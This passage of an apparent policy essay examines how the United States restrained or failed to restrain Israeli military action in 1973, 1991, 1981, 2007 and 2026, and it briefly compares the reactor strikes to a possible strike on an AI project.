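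The 1977 and 1982 Lebanon cases are the most similar, because in both Menachem Begin was prime minister and the United States was Israel's main arms supplier. In September 1977 Israel sent American-made armored vehicles into southern Lebanon. President Jimmy Carter told Begin that this broke the terms on which Israel had received them, and that he would have to inform Congress and end further deliveries if the operation did not stop. Begin withdrew the force.

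In May 1982 Begin's defense minister, Ariel Sharon, described plans for an invasion to Secretary of State Alexander Haig. Haig answered that Israel would need an internationally recognized provocation, which Sharon could take as conditional permission. Haig was also more sympathetic to Israel's aims than the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The best alternative Washington could offer for dealing with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in southern Lebanon was the cease-fire its envoy had arranged the year before. That cease-fire had mostly held, but Israel wanted to remove the PLO's forces before they grew, so the invasion was largely preventive. When it began on 6 June, the Israeli government spoke of an advance of about 40 kilometers, but the army went on to besiege Beirut.

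The contrast fits Pressman's theory well. Carter knew what Israel was doing and threatened to withhold something Israel needed, while Ronald Reagan's administration was divided and did not know how far Sharon meant to go. But Begin had much less to lose by giving up the small operation of 1977, so the same threat might not have stopped the 1982 invasion.

### The morning of 6 October 1973

The attack that Israel considered in 1973 was pre-emptive in the strictest sense. At 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, an aide woke Prime Minister Golda Meir with a warning from a Mossad source in Egypt that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Four hours later she met her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar. Elazar wanted to strike first. *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2023) quotes his argument that Israel's air force could destroy Syria's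 air force at noon and then attack its anti-aircraft missiles, which would free Israeli planes to hit the Syrian army as it advanced. He said this would save many lives.

Dayan opposed the strike for political reasons. Meir put off a formal decision, but according to the Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), she had decided against striking. But she sided with Elazar on calling up more reserves than Dayan wanted. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first, "although it would make things much easier for us".

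It was then 4:15 in New York, where Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was asleep until an aide woke him at about six. Kissinger (1973) told Nixon in *Report to the President* that he had called the Soviet ambassador and then the Israeli chargé d'affaires, Mordechai Shalev, and had told Shalev that "there must be no preemptive strike". Kissinger was not yet convinced that the Arabs meant to attack. Quandt reported that morning, in *Memorandum From William B. Quandt of the National Security Council Staff*, that American intelligence still saw no sign of an imminent attack. Kissinger later recalled half believing that Egypt and Syria had misread Israel's intentions, in which case an Israeli strike would have started an avoidable war.

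Kissinger passed Israel's assurance to the Soviet ambassador and the Egyptian foreign minister. He then told Shalev that the United States had now made a commitment on Israel's behalf. Breaking the promise would have embarrassed Washington in front of Moscow and Cairo. Israel had to keep it for only another hour or so, because Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. Israeli time, well before Israel expected them.

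### Pressure, or anticipation of it

On 23 October Kissinger told his staff that it was "total nonsense" to say the United States had prevented an Israeli first strike. Shalom thinks the documents contradict him, and Burr notes that Kissinger never acknowledged his advice against pre-emption. Shalom cites the call to Shalev and Meir's statement to her ministers on 6 October that Israel had received an "order" from the Americans not to start. This is good evidence that Washington applied pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed anything that day, because Meir had given Keating her promise almost two hours before Kissinger woke up. She may also have told her ministers about an American order to share the blame for a choice she had already made.

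Kissinger had influenced that choice earlier by telling two successive Israeli ambassadors, Yitzhak Rabin and Simcha Dinitz, that Israel should never let itself be accused of starting a war. Burr quotes the advice as "whatever happens, don't be the one that strikes first". Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days, and she believed they would be harder to get if Israel fired first. She had also been foreign minister in 1957, when Eisenhower's pressure forced Israel to leave Sinai after the 1956 war, and Tsoref writes that she was determined not to start another war without American consent. Eisenhower's pressure therefore helped to prevent an Israeli first strike in 1973.

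Pressman's definition includes anticipated restraint, so he can count 1973 as a success. The case fits less well with his emphasis on power mobilization, because Kissinger neither withheld nor offered any supplies that morning, and Meir worked out for herself what Israel might lose.

Israel also had its own reasons to wait. Sudetic argues in *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973* that Israeli leaders felt they had no choice but to strike first in 1967, whereas in 1973 their new borders and confidence in their army persuaded them that the state's survival was not at stake. Meir's ministers also doubted that the world would accept a first strike from a country with such wide borders. Israel was willing to wait for an attack it expected within hours largely because its leaders thought it could withstand it. By the next afternoon, Syrian units were close to the bridges over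 the Jordan River. Meir then told her colleagues that if Israel were ever in such a situation again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start".

Meir immediately sought American help in return for her restraint. On 7 October Dinitz told Kissinger that her decision not to strike first put the United States under a moral obligation to help. Kissinger praised the decision but said that supplying aircraft would be difficult. By 9 October Israel had lost about 500 tanks, and the large American airlift did not begin until the 14th. It is uncertain how much her restraint influenced the airlift. Moscow was resupplying Egypt and Syria, and Nixon and Kissinger did not want Soviet-armed states to win the war, so they might well have helped Israel even if it had struck first.

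### The missile attacks of 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush assembled a coalition to expel Iraqi forces. Its members included Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and American officials feared that these governments would leave if Israel joined the war. Saddam Hussein had threatened to fire missiles at Israel, and few people expected Israel to hold back if he did. In November the Israeli journalist Zeev Schiff wrote in *Shamir to Saddam* (1990) that Israeli retaliation was "certain" and that American policymakers were mistaken if they thought they could talk Israel out of it.

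Four days before the bombing of Iraq began, Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, arrived in Israel with Paul Wolfowitz, an undersecretary of defense. They asked Israel not to attack Iraq pre-emptively and to stay out of the war. Moshe Arens, then Israel's defense minister, says in *27 years since the Gulf War* that they promised American forces would eliminate the missile threat within days, and that Washington would accept an Israeli response if those forces failed.

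Iraq fired its first missiles at Israel on the night of 17 January. They were mostly a longer-range Iraqi version of the Soviet Scud. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* puts the number that struck in or near Israel during the war at 42, while other counts range from 39 to 43. Most did little harm. The worst attack up to that point hit the Tel Aviv area on 22 January. It wounded at least 70 people, and three others died of heart attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Day in the Gulf* (1991).

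Once the missiles had landed, any Israeli response would have been both retaliation and an attempt to stop further launches. Washington used threats, physical denial and substitutes for Israeli action to prevent it.

### Threats and physical denial

Pressman writes that Washington used inducements and the threat of punitive policies, but its public tone was gentle. Bush and Secretary of State James Baker telephoned Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir on 18 January, and Bush then called almost every day. Eagleburger soon returned to Israel and said publicly that the United States had "never questioned Israel's right to respond to attack", as the Los Angeles Times' *Eagleburger Thanks Israel for Restraint* reported. This allowed Shamir to present restraint as his own decision. On 23 January, the morning after the attack on Tel Aviv, Eagleburger brought Shamir a message from Bush before the cabinet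 met to consider retaliation, according to JTA's *Israel Considers Retaliation but Shamir Leaning Against It*.

Withholding codes and intelligence did more to limit what Israel could do. Western Iraq was full of coalition aircraft. Military planes identify themselves by answering radar queries with a coded signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a plane that gives the wrong answer may look hostile. The United States refused to give Israel the codes, so Israeli pilots would have risked being shot down by their own ally. Arens, in Israel Hayom's *The real Yitzhak Shamir*, calls them "communication codes" that would have let the two countries' aircraft contact one another, and says an Israeli air operation was effectively impossible without them. The Americans also refused to share satellite photographs or fly joint reconnaissance missions, so Israel had little idea where to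 find the launchers.

Jordan was another obstacle, because the direct route to western Iraq crossed its airspace. King Hussein had told Shamir before the crisis that he would send planes against any aircraft that violated Jordanian airspace.

Denial of this kind has an advantage over a threat because the patron does not have to convince its ally that it would carry out a punishment. But it worked in 1991 only because American planes were already flying where Israel wanted to fight. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, no coalition air force was in the way. Washington could also remove this barrier. When Arens told Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, on 11 February that Israel would have to act, Cheney replied that American forces would then leave the area to the Israelis. Arens later said the two sides had agreed that coalition aircraft would stay out of the area west of a set line.

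### The Patriots and the launcher hunt

The United States offered Israel two substitutes for retaliation. The first was the Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile that the Army had adapted to shoot at ballistic missiles. Washington rushed batteries to Israel after the first attacks, and Israel had six by the end of the war. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the better the Patriots worked, the more restraint Israel could show. The official added that this was "not a quid pro quo". Eagleburger also denied a deal, according to JTA's *U.S. Diplomat Denies Any Deal Tying Patriots No Retaliation*.

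The Patriots were much less effective than they looked on television. Arens says they intercepted no missiles over Israel, and that Bush's own officials had told him otherwise. The Army's revised estimate was a success rate of about 40 percent in Israel. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 1992 that there was strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the whole war. The true figure is hard to establish, partly because many of the Iraqi missiles broke up on their own as they fell. Middle East Watch found that four months after the war, Israeli military censors still restricted information about where the missiles had landed and whether Patriots had hit them.

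The second substitute was an American hunt for the Scud launchers, which Israel wanted to attack itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, most of them in the first three weeks, and describes American and British commandos searching western Iraq. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* reports that senior air commanders did not consider the Scud much of a military threat. Charles Horner, who led the American air forces, called it "a lousy weapon". Leaders in Washington cared more about the political consequences, so the coalition diverted aircraft to the hunt.

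Iraq's launches fell from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards, a drop the Department of Defense (1996) credits to the hunt. Coalition pilots reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers, but the official air power survey concluded that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys or other vehicles. The aircraft and commandos may have forced launch crews to hide and move more often without destroying much of their equipment, which would explain both findings. Ehud Barak, then Israel's deputy chief of staff, credited ground operations in western Iraq, particularly British ones, with dramatically reducing the fire on Israel.

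Neither substitute fulfilled Eagleburger and Wolfowitz's promise, but both weakened the case for an Israeli attack. When Arens met Bush on 11 February, the president asked, "What can your air force do that the US air force cannot do?" Arens did not want to reveal his plan, so he said only that Israel would use other means.

### The money

Shamir hoped that restraint would earn him goodwill in Washington, but the two governments had not agreed beforehand on what Israel would receive in return. According to *The prospects of american pressure on Israel*, the United States at first refused to compensate Israel for its war costs. In March 1991 Congress approved $650 million in emergency aid. Israel also wanted $10 billion in loan guarantees to help settle Soviet immigrants, and its ambassador announced in the spring that it would ask for them in September, according to MERIP's *Bush Locks Horns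 with Shamir* (1991). Bush delayed the guarantees because Shamir would not stop building settlements in the occupied territories, and agreed to them only after Shamir lost office in 1992.

This particularly disappointed Shamir, who Arens believes held back in 1991 partly to soften American opposition to those same settlements. An ally that expects a reward for restraint and gets a dispute instead has less reason to cooperate the next time.

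### Would Israel have attacked anyway?

Israeli leaders had good reasons to stay out of the war, apart from American pressure. The coalition was destroying the army of one of Israel's most dangerous enemies without Israel having to fight. Eisenberg's *Restraint or Retaliation?* lists that destruction among six interests that guided the Israeli decision, along with closer ties to the United States and better relations with the rest of the world. Israel had lost few lives, and Shamir's traditional rivals praised him for waiting. Arens says that in the first half of the war he and Shamir both thought an air attack was impractical because Israeli bombing would add almost nothing to what the coalition was already doing.

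But Israel's prospects were poor partly because of American policy. Its air force lacked photographs and codes that Washington had refused to supply, and its planes would have added little because the Americans were already flying so many sorties against the launchers. The American measures were meant to change Israel's calculation, so that calculation is not really a rival explanation.

The Israelis who took part disagree about how close Israel came to attacking. Barak remembers Shamir slamming his hand on the table and refusing an operation that Arens, the chief of staff and the air force commander all wanted. Arens calls the idea that Shamir resisted throughout "a myth". By the fourth week of the war, the army was ready to land commandos in western Iraq with support from attack helicopters, and Arens says Shamir was willing to consider it. Shamir's memoirs mention no such plan. He wrote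 that the decision not to respond went against his principles more than any other, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he saw nothing to gain from an attack.

The danger to the coalition may have been smaller than Bush told Shamir. Arens writes that King Fahd of Saudi Arabia assured Baker in November 1990 that Saudi forces would keep fighting beside the Americans if Israel defended itself, and that Washington never told Israel about this assurance. On 18 January, Saudi officials said that Arab governments would probably stay in the coalition, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Friday, January 18, 1991* (1991). But Bush could not be sure that Egypt and Syria would stay, so he had reason to keep Israel out of the war even if he trusted the Saudi assurance.

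Luck also helped. Arens was sure that Shamir would approve the raid if a missile killed many Israelis. On 25 February a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Two days later Israel planned a test flight through Jordanian airspace to see how the Jordanians would react, but bad weather grounded it, and the war ended before Israel could try again.

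## The reactor strikes of 1981 and 2007, which no patron stopped

Israel's bombings of an Iraqi reactor on 7 June 1981 and a Syrian one on 6 September 2007 are the closest historical matches to a strike on an AI project. Both were preventive, since neither reactor was running yet and neither country had a bomb. Each was a single raid on one facility, and each time Israeli leaders argued that the target would soon become too dangerous to bomb. Unlike in 1991, Washington had no physical barrier in place to stop either strike.

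### What Begin told Washington in 1980

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. Such reactors can turn uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. That year Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried sabotage before it bombed the reactor. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979, damaging two reactor cores meant for Iraq.

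Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, also asked Washington for help. The American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, recounted their exchanges in a cable two days after the raid, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981). On 17 July 1980, Begin gave him an emotional message asking President Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis warned Washington that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly with an air strike. When he brought back a reassuring answer in August, Begin told him that Israel "does not intend to rely on promises".

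On 30 September, early in the Iran-Iraq war, two Iranian jets attacked the site. They did little damage but frightened away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned its own strike for that autumn and put it off because work on the reactor had stopped. If he was right, this accidental delay did more to restrain Israel than anything Washington had said.

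Lewis met Begin again on 17 December and told him that the United States was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their help to Iraq, and that "precipitate action" against the reactor would be a severe setback for peace in the Middle East. He mentioned no penalty for such action. He also told Begin that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about how far Iraq had got, so Washington had little left to dispute except what to do about it. Lewis expected the meeting to satisfy Begin for a time, and he asked for authority to brief him every two or three months.

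The briefings never took place. Carter had lost the November election, and his White House was already reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not discover. Avner, a former adviser to Begin, quotes Lewis as saying that officials prepared a paper for the new administration but classified it so highly that neither Alexander Haig, the next secretary of state, nor the incoming White House staff ever saw it. Begin did not raise the subject with Lewis again, and Lewis had no instructions to bring it up.

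The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* argues that Begin probably took the new administration's silence as implied consent. That is plausible, though Begin said after the raid that his government had decided on it many months earlier and that only obstacles had held it up. More meetings might have changed only the date. Pressman's first condition for restraint is that the ally must not deceive its patron. Israel concealed the date, but it had made its intentions plain, and Washington lost track of them on its own.

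### The closing window

Begin argued that Israel had to attack in June, before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive fallout. American officials accepted part of this argument. In *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, a memorandum drafted for President Reagan, Feith (1981) wrote that the reactor could have started within weeks of the raid, once the remaining fuel arrived. Lewis thought the narrow window was credible if one accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years was an intolerable risk. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, later disputed the claim that bombing the reactor after it started would have contaminated Baghdad.

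Begin also faced an election at the end of June, which Lewis thought had some relevance. The opposition leader, Shimon Peres, preferred to keep trying diplomacy. According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), Peres believed he had an understanding with France's new president, François Mitterrand, that France would stop helping Iraq with nuclear technology. But in late May Mitterrand's foreign minister had said that France would honor its existing agreements.

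France had done more than Begin knew or was willing to credit. The National Security Archive's *CIA and U.S. diplomats warned in 1979-1980 that Israel might attack* (2021) reports that the French had taken "preventive measures" to block an Iraqi weapon without telling the Iraqis. Pressman recommends this sort of substitute for an attack, but a secret safeguard run by a government Begin distrusted could not reassure him.

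### The raid and the penalty

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). Begin told Lewis about the raid by telephone only after the planes had returned. The Jerusalem Post's *Begin on eve of Osirak raid* reports that Lewis objected that Israel had bought the aircraft for self-defense only, and that Begin asked what greater act of self-defense there could be.

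The law left room for that reply. The Arms Export Control Act and a 1952 agreement with Israel limited American weapons to purposes such as "legitimate self-defense", but neither text defined the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. On 10 June Haig reported to Congress that Israel "may" have committed a substantial violation, and Reagan suspended the delivery of four F-16s. Because of the word "may", the report was not a formal finding of a violation, which would have stopped all arms transfers to Israel until the violation ended, as Kimmitt (1981) advised the White House in *Israeli Strike*. Neither the president nor Congress ever made such a finding.

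Reagan's advisers disagreed about how severely to punish Israel. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to stop all military aid, and Haig opposed him. Haig then described the argument to the Israeli ambassador, Ephraim Evron, who reported the conversation in the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office, Subject* (1981). Haig said that he agreed with Israel's objections to the suspension and that the United States would veto any UN sanctions. He was also certain that the suspension would end before Begin visited Washington in September. Israel therefore had good reason, on the day the suspension began, to expect it to end within three months.

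The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June with American support. The resolution strongly condemned the attack, called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection, and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

By August the United States was withholding fourteen F-16s and two F-15s, mainly because of the fighting in Lebanon rather than the reactor strike. Israel had bombed Beirut in July, and Haig said Reagan had held back more planes because of the fighting, according to JTA's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s*. Reagan lifted the suspension on 17 August, and Israel received all the aircraft. According to JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes*, Haig said Washington had neither sought nor received any assurance about how Israel would use American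 weapons in future. He thought the suspension had served its purpose by conveying American "discomfort".

### What so mild a penalty taught

The 1981 raid showed that Israel could destroy a reactor and lose almost nothing. *The US and the Israeli raid on the Iraqi Osiraq nuclear reactor* (2020) concludes that the mild reaction amounted in practice to indirect recognition of Israel's right to destroy its Arab enemies' reactors. Within a year of the raid, Israel had also bombed PLO headquarters in Beirut, annexed the Golan Heights and invaded Lebanon.

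The Wilson Center's essay on the raid explains the same events differently. It argues that the suspension and the UN vote infuriated Israeli officials and that a large American arms sale to Saudi Arabia that autumn widened the rift, so Washington lost influence just when it needed it. On this reading, the response angered Israel enough to damage the relationship but was too light to change its behavior. But Begin had separate reasons for each of his later actions, and nothing shows that a tougher penalty in June would have stopped him from invading Lebanon a year later.

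Washington's failure to ask for anything in return is easier to criticize. In 1968 Cyrus Vance at least got South Korea's president to promise consultation before his next reprisal. In 1981 the administration held back sixteen aircraft that Israel wanted, then released them without getting a similar promise.

The raid harmed American diplomacy, even though the United States had not known about it beforehand. The CIA (1981) judged on 1 July that the attack had badly damaged Washington's ability to bring Arabs and Israelis to the bargaining table. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, after a vote to reject Israel's credentials. It returned the following February, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Reagan had decided almost at once against severe punishment.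 "We are not turning on Israel," he wrote in his diary, because he thought that would invite the Arabs to attack. This was another case of Snyder's indirect dependence, in which a patron holds back from disciplining an ally because it does not want to weaken it.

### The Syrian reactor

In March 2007 Mossad agents copied files from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), the files included about three dozen photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They showed North Korean workers and a plutonium reactor closely resembling North Korea's at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert decided to destroy the reactor. Unlike Begin, he took his evidence to the Americans and asked them to bomb it.

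Olmert told Washington before he told his own security cabinet, because he thought a dozen ministers were more likely to leak the secret. In *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, Wertman (2022), who interviewed Olmert and other participants, writes that Olmert believed Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the United States than against Israel, and that an American strike would also impress Iran. Most of the Israeli general staff thought Israel should act alone.

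American intelligence confirmed that the building was a reactor but had not found the other parts of a weapons program, such as a plant to extract the plutonium. The CIA director, Michael Hayden, therefore told President George W. Bush that he had only "low confidence" that such a program existed. After the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, that was a serious obstacle to an American strike. Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies called the site a weapons program. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to strike anyway. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a regional war and preferred diplomacy.

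On 13 July Bush told Olmert by telephone that he had chosen diplomacy. According to Makovsky, the plan was to send Syria an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor, overseen by the five permanent members of the Security Council. Olmert objected that President Bashar al-Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Israeli officials also worried that a public demand would give Assad time to bring in air defenses, or even to put a kindergarten beside the site. Olmert told Wertman that he answered, "You are telling me you will not act, so we will act." Bush replied that the United States would not get in his way, and promised that American officials would say nothing.

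Israel's new defense minister, Ehud Barak, wanted more time to prepare for a war with Syria. He argued that Israel could safely bomb the reactor even shortly after it started. Olmert and the military disagreed because fallout might contaminate the Euphrates. By the end of August, soil samples from near the site suggested the reactor was almost ready. On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The security cabinet met the next day, fearing the secret was about to come out, and eight Israeli jets destroyed the building that night. The raid killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

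Olmert then called Bush, who was in Australia, to report that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore". Syria said only that its defenses had driven off Israeli aircraft. The United States stayed silent for months before briefing Congress in April 2008. It did not suspend any deliveries, although Israel had again used American-built planes.

### Failed restraint or consent?

An Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert never asked for a green light and Bush never gave him a red one, so Olmert "saw it as green". A review in Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel's Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019) says there was a red light, but Olmert's readiness to act alone turned it green.

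In the July call, Bush briefly tried to restrain Olmert by offering an alternative to the attack, but Olmert turned it down. Bush still had at least two ways to stop the raid. He could have warned Olmert, as Gates had suggested, that a unilateral strike might jeopardize the whole relationship between the two countries, or he could have announced the discovery himself, which would have ended any chance of surprise. He did neither and promised secrecy. That helped Israel, because its planners expected Assad to retaliate only if he was publicly humiliated. Bush is therefore better described as having consented to the raid. He did not want to bomb the reactor, but there is little sign that he minded losing the argument with Olmert.

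Much of this account depends on what the participants chose to say later. Bush's promise not to interfere comes from Olmert, who had an interest in showing that he had not defied Washington. Elliott Abrams, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, remembered the call as the end of cooperation on the plan. In an interview summarized by Daily Alert, he said it was clear that Israel would share nothing more and "would let us know afterward". Makovsky, however, reports that an Olmert aide told the White House on 1 September that preparations were nearly complete, but not when the raid would take place. The Americans also disagree among themselves. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, rejected as "revisionist and misleading" an account by the journalist Bob Woodward that faulted Cheney for ignoring the lessons of past intelligence failures.

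*A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) compares Israeli decisions on whether to warn Washington before attacking. It finds that consultation did not guarantee American approval but did limit American anger. Israel faced minor consequences after Begin surprised Reagan with the 1981 strike, and none after Olmert consulted Bush before the 2007 strike. An ally drawing on both cases would learn to inform its patron early and then decide for itself whether to attack.

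### Did bombing Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

Supporters of the 1981 raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States ten years later. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter describes but rejects, says that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead. He says this route had supply and engineering problems that Iraq could not solve in time. Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, and even an advanced bomb needs about five kilograms.

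Most estimates were far lower. The Iraqis expected about two kilograms of plutonium a year, the French about four, the Israelis about eight and the CIA about one. Reiter adds that Iraq would have had trouble making any plutonium in secret. Producing enough for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of French technicians and IAEA inspectors. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off. Iraq would still have needed to build the rest of the bomb, and by 1991 it had not fully worked out how.

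Reiter argues that the raid made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and moved out of the inspectors' sight. By 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994.

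Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Ten years later, despite the program's inefficiency, Iraq was close to building a bomb. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed, not the raid, stopped the program.

The two scholars disagree about Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating. If Saddam did give that order, the raid expanded an existing weapons effort rather than starting one. The war with Iran might also have led him to spend more on nuclear weapons even without the raid. There is strong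 evidence that the program grew and became secret after 1981, but it is less certain how much of that growth the raid caused. The claim that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years looks weak, because Osirak was a poor source of plutonium.

Syria is not known to have built another reactor, and a civil war began there four years after the raid. Syria had also relied on North Korea for the reactor's design, whereas Iraq had a large scientific staff of its own. A raid probably delays a program longer when the target cannot easily replace what it has lost.

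The dispute was of little use to Washington at the time. A patron could in principle warn its ally that an attack would backfire, but most of the evidence for that view came years later, from Iraqi scientists and documents. In December 1980 the American ambassador told Begin that the two countries' experts saw the danger in much the same way.

### Why the raids were hard to stop

Unlike the Suez invasion, these raids left no troops for Washington to force out afterward, so any pressure had to come before takeoff, when Washington might not know the date. In 1981, Begin's pilots flew low and evaded American radar planes stationed in Saudi Arabia. In 2007, Olmert told Bush that he would attack but not when.

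Israel also owned everything it needed for the raid. Taiwan could not raid China's nuclear sites in 1963 without American transport planes, but in 1981 Washington could withhold only the F-16s that Israel had not yet received. Nor was a short raid likely to leave Israel in need of resupply. In 1973 Golda Meir declined to strike first partly because she expected to need American weapons within days. Begin could expect to need none, provided that Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. A patron has more leverage when the target can hit back hard, because the attacker will then want help. Olmert wanted the Americans to do the bombing partly because he feared a Syrian counterattack.

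Only very large threats could have outweighed the stakes as Israeli leaders saw them. Both prime ministers believed that the reactor they faced endangered the country's existence, whereas the missiles Shamir faced in 1991 did limited damage. With such an ally, a patron may do better to postpone the deadline than to threaten heavier penalties for attacking. The flight of the French and Italian technicians in 1980 apparently put the deadline off by eight months, although neither Washington nor Israel had arranged it. France could have delayed it further by withholding the last of the fuel, which would have kept the reactor from starting up and removed Begin's main reason for attacking in June.

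## Israel, Iran and American consent in 2026

Iran could retaliate much harder than Iraq could in 1981 or Syria could in 2007, so Israel needed American help more if it wanted to attack. Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, which the United States joined, and the two countries attacked together in February 2026. Iran responded to the February attack with strikes on Israel and on Gulf states allied with Washington, according to the Associated Press' *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026). Iran also almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 percent of the oil and gas traded worldwide. A cease-fire began in April. An agreement reached in June soon broke down, and sporadic exchanges of fire continued into the autumn.

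President Donald Trump had fought beside Israel in both wars, but in June and again in November 2026 he tried to hold back Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In June Israel wanted to retaliate for missiles that Iran had just fired. In November it reportedly wanted to start new strikes when no Iranian attack was known to be imminent. The November case is therefore closer to a preventive attack.

### The missile exchange of June

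Israel had joined the April cease-fire but kept fighting Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. Iran suspended its talks with Washington over the fighting on 1 June, according to the Korean news site fnnews (2026). At about the same time, Trump made an angry call that stopped a planned Israeli attack on Beirut. Israel struck Beirut anyway on 7 June, after Hezbollah fired on northern Israel. Iran responded with missiles, as it had vowed to do, although some Israeli officers had thought it was bluffing.

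Trump called Netanyahu that evening and asked him not to retaliate. Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Trump told him either the United States would get a deal with Iran within days, making Israeli strikes unnecessary, or the talks would fail and Trump might lead the strikes himself. Netanyahu answered that doing nothing would show that Iran could deter both countries. He later told his ministers that Trump had asked whether the missiles had killed anyone. They had not, but Netanyahu refused to accept a rule that Israel would respond only to deaths, according to *Netanyahu says Trump pressed him to curb Israel’s response to Iranian attacks* (Ettinger, 2026).

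The two sides understood the call differently. Israel National News' *Netanyahu agrees to hold off on Iran strike after call With Trump* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Netanyahu pushed back but "pseudo agreed" to stand down. The official thought Trump had bought some time and that no Israeli strike was imminent. An Israeli source told Axios that Netanyahu had heard opposition but "not a firm 'Don't'". Israel's Channel 12 reported that Trump refused to give Netanyahu a green light but added that Netanyahu had his "own calculations". Netanyahu could easily have taken this as permission to decide for himself. He seems to have neither promised to hold off nor said that he would attack. After consulting his commanders, he ordered strikes that night.

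Accounts differ on how much warning Washington got. Trump said Israel gave "very late notice" and that the attack was already on its way. But an Israeli official confirmed that Netanyahu and his colleagues had spoken to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that night to reach an understanding on targets. Trump also said he had managed to limit the attack. That would have required knowing about it in time, unless he meant the larger strike he stopped the next day.

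Israeli sources gave a different account in *Behind Israel's halted Iran strike* (Eichner, 2026). They said Trump went to bed expecting a limited Israeli strike, and that the Israeli military had given its target list to US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region. Their account doesn't clearly separate the Beirut and Iran strikes, so the list may have covered only Beirut.

Katz (2026), in *Striking Iran without US green light strengthened Israeli deterrence*, suggests that the two governments may have quietly agreed on a limited strike because Trump wanted Tehran to see that dragging out the talks would have consequences. The conversation with Rubio fits this reading, but an American official told Axios that Trump had expressly told Netanyahu he did not support the attack. If Katz is right, Trump consented to Sunday night's strike, much as Bush consented in 2007, and his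 complaints afterward were meant for Iran to hear.

### The strike that Trump stopped

Israel's first strikes hit radar systems, air-defense batteries, weapons plants and a petrochemical facility. Iran fired a new barrage at Tel Aviv, and two more rounds of strikes followed on Monday morning. American forces took no part in the Israeli attacks but helped shoot down the Iranian missiles.

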